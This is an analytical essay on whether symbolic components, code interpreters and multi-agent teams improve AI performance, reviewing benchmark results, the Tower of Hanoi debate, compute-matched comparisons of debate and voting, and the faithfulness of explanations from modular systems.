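Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, contains research-level problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

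The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Those corrections could explain only part of such a large rise. A model can also reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning. Epoch AI has usually let models run Python code on these problems, so the scores don't measure what a model can do alone.

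On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). If 5% of the manuscripts had a serious mistake, about 36 would be wrong, and without a checker mathematicians would have to read all 722 to find them. Automated checking therefore becomes more valuable as models produce proofs faster than people can read them.

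Anyone can recheck a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust the model or the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, as with any translation for a solver.

| Result | Symbolic part in training | Symbolic part when answering | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 olympiad | Lean and the geometry engine | Lean and the geometry engine | Two outside mathematicians, using olympiad rules |
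| General models, 2025 olympiad | Not public | None | Olympiad graders for Google; former medallists recruited by OpenAI for its own model |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | Not public | Probably Python | Comparison with Epoch AI's answers |
| OpenAI's 2026 manuscripts | Not public | Lean for many of the final proofs | Anyone can rerun the Lean proofs; the others depend on expert review |

### Apple's puzzles

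In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models break down on problems that a simple program can solve. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, without tools, on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 8 disks need 255.

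The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones, at around 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made no meaningful difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at exact computation and lacked a general method for such puzzles.

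The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Gary Marcus later dismissed the reply as an error-ridden joke. But at least one of its objections was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. They later limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that the models already failed with three, which takes only 11 moves.

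Lawsen also argued that the models failed because a complete list of moves was too long. His own revised arithmetic weakens this objection, since at about 10 tokens a move, a list for 8 disks takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. He suggested that the models stopped before reaching that limit, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of the 255.

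Two other experiments suggest that models make mistakes in the moves themselves. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at 4 disks and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, the model solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, so solution length was a poor guide to difficulty. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for up to 8 disks and found that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

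In his most useful experiment, Lawsen asked the models for a short program instead of a list of moves. They wrote programs that solved the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves, though he ran too few trials for a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had ruled out tools on purpose, because such programs are probably in the training data and they wanted to test the model's own reasoning. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but someone who only needs the puzzle solved would do better to let the model write the program and have a computer run it.

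### The same model with and without code

All of those models are now old, but newer ones still gain a great deal from running code when a task requires long, exact computation. The clearest evidence comes from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on the same problems with and without a code interpreter.

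In the test, a hidden formula labels each row of bits 0 or 1. The formula combines many terms by exclusive or (XOR), so the label is 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 labelled rows. It has to identify the next term by choosing 3 of 12 variables, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

Suppose the known terms equal 1, 0 and 1 on some row. Their XOR is 0, so if the label is 1, the next term must equal 1 on that row. The model has to remove the known terms from every row and then work out which three variables explain the remaining values. On average, half of the known terms equal 1 in a row. Across all rows, the model has to do about 240 small calculations with 15 known terms and about 4,080 with 255.

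| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more requests to GPT-5.6 Sol with code ended in server errors. Even if these count as failures, its success rate with code is 88%, compared with 1% without it.

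Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing a program helps even if nothing runs it. They let two small Qwen models solve one step with code, left the program and its output in view, and then switched off the interpreter for the next step. Accuracy fell below 1%, and three chances to revise the answer didn't help, so the benefit came from running the code.

Here a symbolic part helps to find the answer, and model size doesn't replace it. With code, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters did almost perfectly at depths where the far stronger models failed without code. The network still mattered, since weaker Qwen models got worse as the number of terms grew, even with code. The task was built to need exact calculation, so the result doesn't carry over to work such as summarising a report.

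### The Tower of Hanoi with a robot

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a Tufts University study, is now a popular argument for neurosymbolic systems. It compared a neurosymbolic system with two versions of π0 on the Tower of Hanoi, played with blocks by a simulated robot arm. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements.

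One version of π0 received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the other received the correct plan one step at a time. The researchers fine-tuned both on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks.

The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of simple stacking and never saw a full game. People labelled the high-level steps in the demonstrations, and a solver turned the labelled steps into planning rules, so nobody wrote the rules of the game by hand. When the system ran, the planner received the starting position and the goal, a separately trained network found the blocks in the camera images, and other small networks moved the arm.

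| | π0, one command | π0, given the correct plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.85 |

It is tempting to credit the planner with the gap on three blocks, but most of it probably has another cause. The game takes seven moves. If each succeeds independently at the rate for a single move, the chances of finishing are

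0.87^7 ≈ 38% for π0 with one command

0.99^7 ≈ 93% for the neurosymbolic system

These figures are close to the actual 34% and 95%, even though the calculation leaves out planning. Duggan and colleagues also report that π0 failed mainly because it grasped or placed blocks badly. The version with the correct plan never finished a game, so a plan helps little if the network can't carry it out reliably.

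Planning matters more in the four-block game, which needs 15 moves and was new to all three systems. The first block should go to the middle, but both versions of π0 tried to put it on the right, as in the three-block game. The neurosymbolic system planned correctly, but one version of π0 was also given the correct plan and the right instruction, and didn't follow that instruction.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus presents the study as vindication of the Apple paper. The failures in the two studies are only partly alike, since the models in the Apple paper made illegal moves in text, while π0 mostly dropped or missed blocks. Marcus acknowledges that the winning system was built for this one purpose and that a more general system would have to work out what each task needs.

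The system with symbolic parts used roughly 1/80 as much energy as π0 for training and about a tenth as much for a three-block game. The training figure covers only the extra training for this game. Including π0's original training would widen the gap, but a company could spread that energy use over many tasks. The study also took place entirely in simulation and compared the system with only one vision-language-action model.

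Adding a planner to an unchanged robot model gives a fairer test. *SkipVLA* (2026) did this with two models, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on three real pick-and-place tasks with 20 trials each. The planner raised success rates and cut average energy use in successful trials by 29.1% for π0.5 and 52.4% for MolmoAct2. These savings are much smaller than 80 to 1, but their cause is clearer.

A planner can also help with longer household tasks. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model reports the few facts that matter for a task, and a symbolic search finds the actions. This arrangement succeeded in 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in the simulator VirtualHome and did better than letting the model choose actions directly, at every model size tested. Planners may become less necessary as general models improve. In the Tufts study, GPT-5 produced an optimal plan from images in 84% of 50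 attempts, and an invalid one in the rest.

### What the ARC-AGI scores measure

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a programmer cannot write the rules in advance, and a network has very few examples to learn from.

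General models have improved quickly on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, verified scores of 9.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, 52.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that symbolic methods scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, as did neural and mixed methods.

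Some of the best systems combine a general model with code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how Poetiq had GPT-5.2 write a program for each ARC puzzle, run it, check the result and fix any errors. The example grids provide a partial check, since a correct program must reproduce all of them. Poetiq also combined several independent runs, so the code may not account for all of its improvement over GPT-5.2 alone.

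AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), is a symbolic program with no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces the example grids, keeping and varying the most promising candidates. Hand-written detectors for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. The search favours short programs because a rule such as "move every shape down" is more likely to fit a new grid than a long list of coloured squares.

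AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. According to ARC Prize, NVARC, the neural system that won its 2025 competition, scored 24.0% at $0.20 a puzzle, more than 5,000 times the cost. However, NVARC was scored on private puzzles that its developers had never seen. A developer can study the public puzzles while writing a program, and may unintentionally tailor the program to them.

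A combination of the two systems scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which is some evidence that they solve different puzzles. The leaderboard and the final ranking use different puzzles, so the gain over 24.0% is approximate. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a demonstration that symbolic search can be cheap to run and readable, and they don't advocate a return to purely symbolic AI. The demonstration is convincing, but a general model at 77.1% is still far more capable.

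ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, discover the goal and plan. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, not just the share of games won. The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra two scores from the same day, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context.

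| Score | Test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, 13.33% | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | No neural network, 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle |
| NVARC, 24.0% | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | Competition limit on computing power |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | ARC-AGI-2, puzzles not published | Large commercial model |
| GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | ARC-AGI-3 games | Same harness for every company's model |
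| GPT-6 Astra, 99.9% | ARC-AGI-3 games | Harness with OpenAI's context features |

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% figure shows what it can do with software suited to it. The 37-point gap shows that comparisons can mislead when they change the model and the harness together. The gap is weak evidence for symbolic reasoning, because managing context means choosing which text the model sees, not drawing conclusions from it.

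### Does Claude Code succeed because it is neurosymbolic?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines a language model with a harness that can read and edit files and run commands. Marcus claims in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. His main evidence is print.ts, a file in Claude Code's leaked source code whose core has 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions. He compares this to classical symbolic AI and concludes that Anthropic didn't trust a language model to do the work alone.

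The file shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional programming, as does other software such as a web browser. The number of branches doesn't show whether they help solve a user's programming problem or only handle matters such as network errors and displaying text. Even if they do help, the leak can't show how much, because it includes no test of Claude Code without them.

A proper test would run an older and a newer model, each with a minimal and a full harness, on the same tasks with the same computing budget. Suppose the older model solved 30% of the tasks with the minimal harness and 40% with the full one, and the newer model solved 60% and 65%. The full harness would add 10 points to the older model and 5 to the newer one, while switching to the newer model would add 30 points with the minimal harness and 25 with the full one. Marcus would be right that the harness helps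 but wrong that it explains most of the success. He would be right about both if the harness added 25 to 30 points and the newer model added 5 to 10.

The parts of the harness should also be judged separately, because an interpreter that runs the model's code is different from a long list of conditions written by Anthropic's engineers. Koplow and colleagues provide strong evidence that the interpreter can matter, but there is less reason to think that the conditions do. Mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness from the researchers behind the coding benchmark SWE-bench, has a core of about 100 lines and gives the model little more than a command line. Strong models have solved more than 70% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with it, so a good coding agent evidently doesn't need 486 branches. The exact score deserves little weight, because OpenAI later found many faulty tests in that benchmark.

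### When the dispute is about words

Marcus counts any system that calls code as neurosymbolic, and Chiatti and colleagues use a similarly broad definition. By that standard nearly every AI product in use is neurosymbolic, including the worst, so the fact that the best ones are too is little evidence that symbolic parts help.

A narrower definition would require the symbolic part to contain knowledge of the task. AlphaGeometry would qualify because people wrote its rules of geometry, but a Python interpreter would not, because it contains nothing about the Tower of Hanoi until the model writes a program. Richard Sutton could accept the interpreter as a general method that turns computation into answers, and Marcus could accept it as symbolic AI, even if they agreed on every experimental result.

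Sutton and Marcus would still disagree about whether developers should build more of their own knowledge into AI systems. Results in mathematics so far favour Sutton, because general models reached olympiad gold without the hand-built geometry engine. The robot experiments are more favourable to Marcus, since explicit planning still improves robot models.

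## Do several agents beat one agent with the same computing budget?

An interpreter does exact calculations that a language model often gets wrong. A second agent adds computation, but what else it adds is less clear, because it usually runs on the same kind of model as the first. Five agents that talk for two rounds make ten calls to a model, while a single agent may make only one. If the five agents do better, the cause could be the conversation or the nine extra calls.

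Extra calls to a model can help a great deal by themselves. With self-consistency, a developer samples several answers from one model and takes the most common. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of five answers is then right about 84% of the time. A team of agents that scored 80% would beat a single call but do worse than the vote.

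### Rules for a fair comparison

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes rules for such comparisons. It lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples and calls to outside tools. Researchers can rarely match all six, so they should decide which ones to match before seeing the results.

A comparison can be informative even if the team and the single agent use different numbers of tokens. Suppose a team answers 70% of questions correctly with 20,000 tokens. If a single agent scores 72% with 10,000 tokens, the team has no advantage at its budget. But if the single agent scores 65% with 10,000 tokens, the result is inconclusive, because the agent might have scored above 70% with another 10,000. To show that the team is better, researchers must give the single agent at least 20,000 tokens and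 let it use them well.

Developers can also mislead themselves by trying many team designs and reporting the best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a choice among 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. A naive test wrongly certified a winner 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a stricter procedure.

### What a debate costs in tokens

In a typical debate, each agent first answers alone. In later rounds it reads the other agents' latest answers and writes a new one. The reading makes a debate more expensive than its number of calls suggests. For K agents and T rounds, the cost in single samples is

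KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. The first term counts the calls. The second counts the messages, since each of the K agents reads K − 1 answers in every round after the first.

Suppose the question and the answer each take 500 tokens, so one sample costs 1,000 and r = 0.5. With five agents and two rounds, the first round costs 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 tokens. In the second round, each agent reads the question and four answers and writes a new answer, which takes 500 + 2,000 + 500 = 3,000 tokens, or 15,000 for all five. The debate therefore costs 20,000 tokens, the same as 20 single samples:

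5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20

A third round raises the computing required to the equivalent of 35 samples. Keeping two rounds but doubling the team to ten agents raises it to 65, because the number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size.

Methods that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. If a provider charges five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, the two-round debate costs about as much as 13 samples, still far more than the five answers the debate started with.

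### Debate against a simple vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a vote in *Debate or Vote*. They used 14 combinations of model and benchmark, with five agents and two rounds of debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives the average accuracies:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.670 |
| Vote of five, without discussion | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents | 0.715 |

Debate scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single run. A vote among the five answers that the agents gave before the debate scored about 3 points higher still and used less computing. The debate therefore undid about two-fifths of the gain from voting.

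A little arithmetic shows how discussion can do harm even when agents correct mistakes more readily than they pick them up. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right at first. During the discussion, 20% of the wrong answers become right and 10% of the right ones become wrong. The agents correct 5 answers but spoil 7.5, so accuracy falls to 72.5%. If only 50 answers had been right at first, the agents would have corrected 10 and spoiled 5. The break-even point is

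0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) ≈ 67%

The calculation treats both rates as constant, although an agent is probably more likely to change its answer when all the others disagree with it. Still, it gives one reason discussion may help weak agents more than strong ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A three-round debate among five copies of the model scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens, while a vote of 16 samples scored 58.1% using 13,982. The difference could be due to chance, but the data ruled out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 points. All five agents ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, while five independent samples did so for only 2.4%. A user who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have been misled much more often by the debate.

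### The PACE audit of nine studies

The preprint's main evidence is an audit of nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. Compared with single agents that had several samples or a matched budget, the teams were on average about 4 percentage points less accurate (−0.042), and they did not beat the single agent in 74% of comparisons. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single run, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could take a majority vote among several of its own answers.

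The average deserves some caution because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a systematic search and warns that the figure does not estimate how often teams help across the literature. The deficit was also much smaller in comparisons that matched a resource (−0.012) than in those that only gave the single agent several samples (−0.051).

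Tran and Kiela (2026) ran one of the stricter tests in the audit. They gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. Teams scored 0.007 lower on average and were ahead in 32 of 96 configurations. This is close to a tie, and excluding one arm, in which a single agent revised its own work, gives teams an average lead of 0.002. The results mainly show that teams rarely gained much over single agents with the same thinking budget.

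### A controlled experiment with 260 configurations

Most studies in the audit used questions that a model can answer without outside help. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested longer tasks that require tools. The study covered 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five architectures and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

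One architecture was a single agent. In an independent team, several agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

The study's preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which its authors later extended to the same 260 configurations, gives the average success rates:

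| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
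| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than single agents on web browsing and 5.6% better on office tasks. On PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Across all the benchmarks and types of team, the average change from a single agent was −0.3%.

The large gain plausibly came from dividing up the research on a company. One agent can read its regulatory filings while others study news and operations, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings. A single agent tended to search these sources one after another and cover too few of them. In PlanCraft, making a diorite wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting.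 The first two jobs mostly produced messages that the team then had to read, which plausibly explains the large loss.

### Whether the budgets were really equal

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations and describe their budgets of reasoning tokens as equal. However, they report that teams took 58% to 515% more turns than single agents. Centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents, but less than a third as many successes per token. The teams therefore seem to have used more tokens in total.

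The teams used more computation than the single agent, which makes the evidence stronger where they lost but weaker for their gain on financial tasks, since one agent might also have done better with a larger budget. The 28-point gain is probably too large for extra computation to explain entirely, but the experiment does not isolate how much of it came from dividing the work.

### When a strong single agent leaves little to gain

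The single agent's success rate best predicted whether a team would help. When that rate was above roughly 45%, adding agents usually brought no benefit. This rule correctly predicted the effect in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

The threshold is approximate. On Workbench, decentralised teams did better than single agents even though single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, centralised teams did much worse than single agents, which were below the threshold. Each configuration on the two benchmarks used to check the rule was tested on only 20 tasks, so its measured success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

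The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headline result implies. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 configurations on six benchmarks provide much less evidence than 260 unrelated experiments. After correcting for this, Kim and colleagues no longer found a significant effect for the term that directly tested whether extra agents help less when the single agent is strong. The term for the single agent's success rate remained significant, but that mainly shows that teams also do well on tasks where one agent does well.

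Their formula for predicting success accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full formula was better at ranking architectures and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks, so there is less reason to trust the ranking for a new kind of task.

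The claims became more cautious as the evidence grew. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (January 2026) described an earlier version with 180 configurations, four benchmarks and an R² of 0.513. They presented its results as the first quantitative scaling principles for agents and expected smarter models to accelerate the need for teams. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Their new title also suggests that better models may need teams less.

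### What the error-amplification factors measure

The January article also gave error-amplification factors, which are easy to misread. Kim and Liu described the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. It was 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams and 17.2 for independent teams.

Independent teams did not fail 17 times as often. Their average success rate was 37.0%, compared with 46.6% for single agents, so the ratio of failures was

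63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18

Kim and colleagues explain in the preprint that they estimated the larger factors from the tokens in the agents' records, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. When measured by failed tasks, the factors were only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ranking still suggests that an orchestrator that checks results causes less wasted work than combining outputs without checking them. It is little evidence about voting, because the independent teams did not vote.

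### Why talking cannot add evidence that everyone already has

Suppose three agents at the bank receive the same pay slips and bank statements. If the applicant has a debt that appears in none of these documents, the agents cannot discover it by exchanging messages, because everything in those messages comes from the documents, the model's training or chance.

Information theory makes this exact. Let Y be the correct answer, X the evidence that all the agents share, E any further evidence that only some of them have, and M all their messages. The quantity I(Y; M | X) measures how much the messages reveal about the answer to someone who already knows X. Since the agents can only write messages based on X, E and chance,

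I(Y; M | X) ≤ I(Y; E | X)

If every agent has the same evidence, the right-hand side is zero, so the messages add no information.

However, the theorem describes an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from X. Real models overlook things. One agent may notice that a payment on page 90 went to a second lender, and its message can help the others even though they had the same page. Similarly, a person multiplying two ten-digit numbers gains no new evidence by working longer, but is more likely to get the right answer. Only experiments can show whether computation is best used on discussion, longer reasoning or voting, which is why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi presents the comparison between debate and voting as an empirical question.

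Dividing evidence among several agents can be less efficient when one agent could read it all. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a test on decisions for a simulated Mars rover. The test compared a group of separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning with a single agent that received all the information. The single agent was much faster and used far fewer tokens. It was also slightly more accurate, but that difference was not statistically significant.

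### Teams with divided evidence

The argument changes when each agent has information the others lack. For example, privacy rules may forbid two banks to pool their records on the same applicant. An agent at each bank could read that bank's records and report only whether the applicant has missed a payment. The reports contain new information, and no single agent could legally read both sets of records.

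Sometimes pieces of information are useless until someone combines them. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows only two of the bits can do no better than guess, because the answer depends on all three.

Different evidence helps a group of agents only if they share it and understand what they receive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had to choose one of four candidates. All five saw evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw a different part of the evidence for the right one.

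| Method | Correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 30 samples, each with partial evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among five agents with partial evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Random guess | 25% | none |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Voting failed because most samples chose the candidate that the shared evidence favoured. Debate did better than voting, so communication had some effect, but the agents would have done better still by guessing. All the agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. With messages copied from unrelated cases, they answered correctly 24.8% of the time, slightly more often than with the real messages. One agent with all the evidence did far better using about a thirtieth of the computing, so pooling the evidence is the better choice when a developer can do it.

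This was a small model, but a more capable one may have the same problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test of eight language models that were told to help other agents and lost nothing by doing so. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Teams may therefore need a fixed form that requires each agent to report everything it knows. The bank could require this of its fraud agent.

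### Parallel work, short reasoning and limited context

Teams are also more likely to beat a single agent when the parts of a task are nearly independent, as in the financial tasks. Programming tasks are often harder to divide than they look, because one change can affect code that another agent is editing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work.

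Whether a team beats a single agent also depends on how long the agents can reason. In the studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, teams were 7.7 points ahead of single agents when reasoning was limited to 100 tokens, but 1.2 to 3.5 points behind when it could run to 500 or more. A developer who sees a team win under a tight limit should first try letting one agent reason for longer.

A single agent also has a limited context window, the amount of text it can read at once. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) analyses what happens when a task exceeds that limit and agents must pass their findings up a hierarchy. Without the limit, one agent reading everything could do at least as well as any hierarchy of summaries.

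A simple example shows how a hierarchy of agents can amplify or destroy information. Suppose three agents with independent errors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 55% of the time, and a coordinator takes the majority answer. If the coordinator reads every message correctly, it is right 57.5% of the time, and further layers improve on that. If it misreads 10% of the messages, its accuracy is 56.0%. If it misreads 20%, its accuracy falls to 54.5%, below that of a single agent, and each new layer brings the result closer to a coin toss. For weak agents in groups of three, extra layers stop helping when coordinators misread one message in six.

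Even a hierarchy that amplifies information may use the budget less well than a single agent. With perfect messages, tripling the number of agents multiplies the group's small advantage over chance by about 1.5. If giving one agent three times the computation would multiply its advantage by 1.7, the single agent is the better choice. Liu and colleagues derive a general condition for this comparison, but they tested it in simulations of simplified agents, not on language models.

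### Different models and independent checks

Agents that make different mistakes give a vote more to work with. If K agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. If different models reduce the correlation to 0.2, the figure rises to about 2.8.

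But the models also need to be good enough. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model of similar size, the correlation fell by 0.175, yet the vote improved by only 0.3 points. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, but mostly because of their stronger member. Different models can also vote without exchanging messages, so a fair test of a mixed team should compare it with a vote among its members.

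Independent checks can make debate less harmful by blocking changes that turn correct answers into wrong ones. In the earlier example, the agents corrected 5 answers and spoiled 7.5. If a program tested each proposed change and allowed all the corrections but only a fifth of the harmful changes, the agents would spoil only 1.5 answers, and accuracy would rise from 75% to 78.5%. As in the ten-step chain of workers and checkers, the benefit depends on the checker not making the same mistakes as the agents.

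But a single agent can use the same program, so researchers must give it to both sides to compare them fairly. In one of the audited comparisons, a team scored 96.5% and its rival 57.0%, but the two had different tools. Such a result may be a good reason to use the tools, but it doesn't show that separate agents were needed.

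## Does a modular system show the real reasons for its output?

An explanation of a decision is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision, not just a plausible story. Modular systems have named parts, which give an auditor more to inspect than a single network does, so their supporters often expect faithful explanations from them. But seeing the parts may not be enough to explain the output. At the bank, an auditor who knows only that a network reads the documents and a written rule decides can't explain a particular decision. An auditor who also has the extracted figures and the rule can follow the inference from figures to decision, but still can't tell from them why the network produced those figures.

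Suppose an applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 1,150 on her debts, but the network misreads the payments as 1,350. The rule calculates 1,350 / 3,000 = 45%, so the bank refuses the loan and tells her that her payments exceed 40% of her income. This explanation accurately describes the calculation, but her real ratio is 38.3%. She can see the figure of 1,350 and dispute it, which she could not do with a bare refusal. But the rule doesn't show whether the network misread a smudged digit or took a number from the wrong column, so the bank can't tell which other applicants it has misjudged.

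Marra and colleagues make the same distinction. If the symbolic part stays explicit while the system runs, its explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but do not cover how the network produced its symbols. A system that used the rule only as a training penalty cannot offer even this partial explanation, because it no longer applies the rule when it runs. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic systems as interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning is limited in complexity and the symbols have the same meanings in the network and in the rules.

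### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first predicts a set of named concepts from the raw input, and the second, which is usually simpler, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the name in 2020, used this kind of model to grade arthritis from knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. The training images had labels for both the concepts and the final grade.

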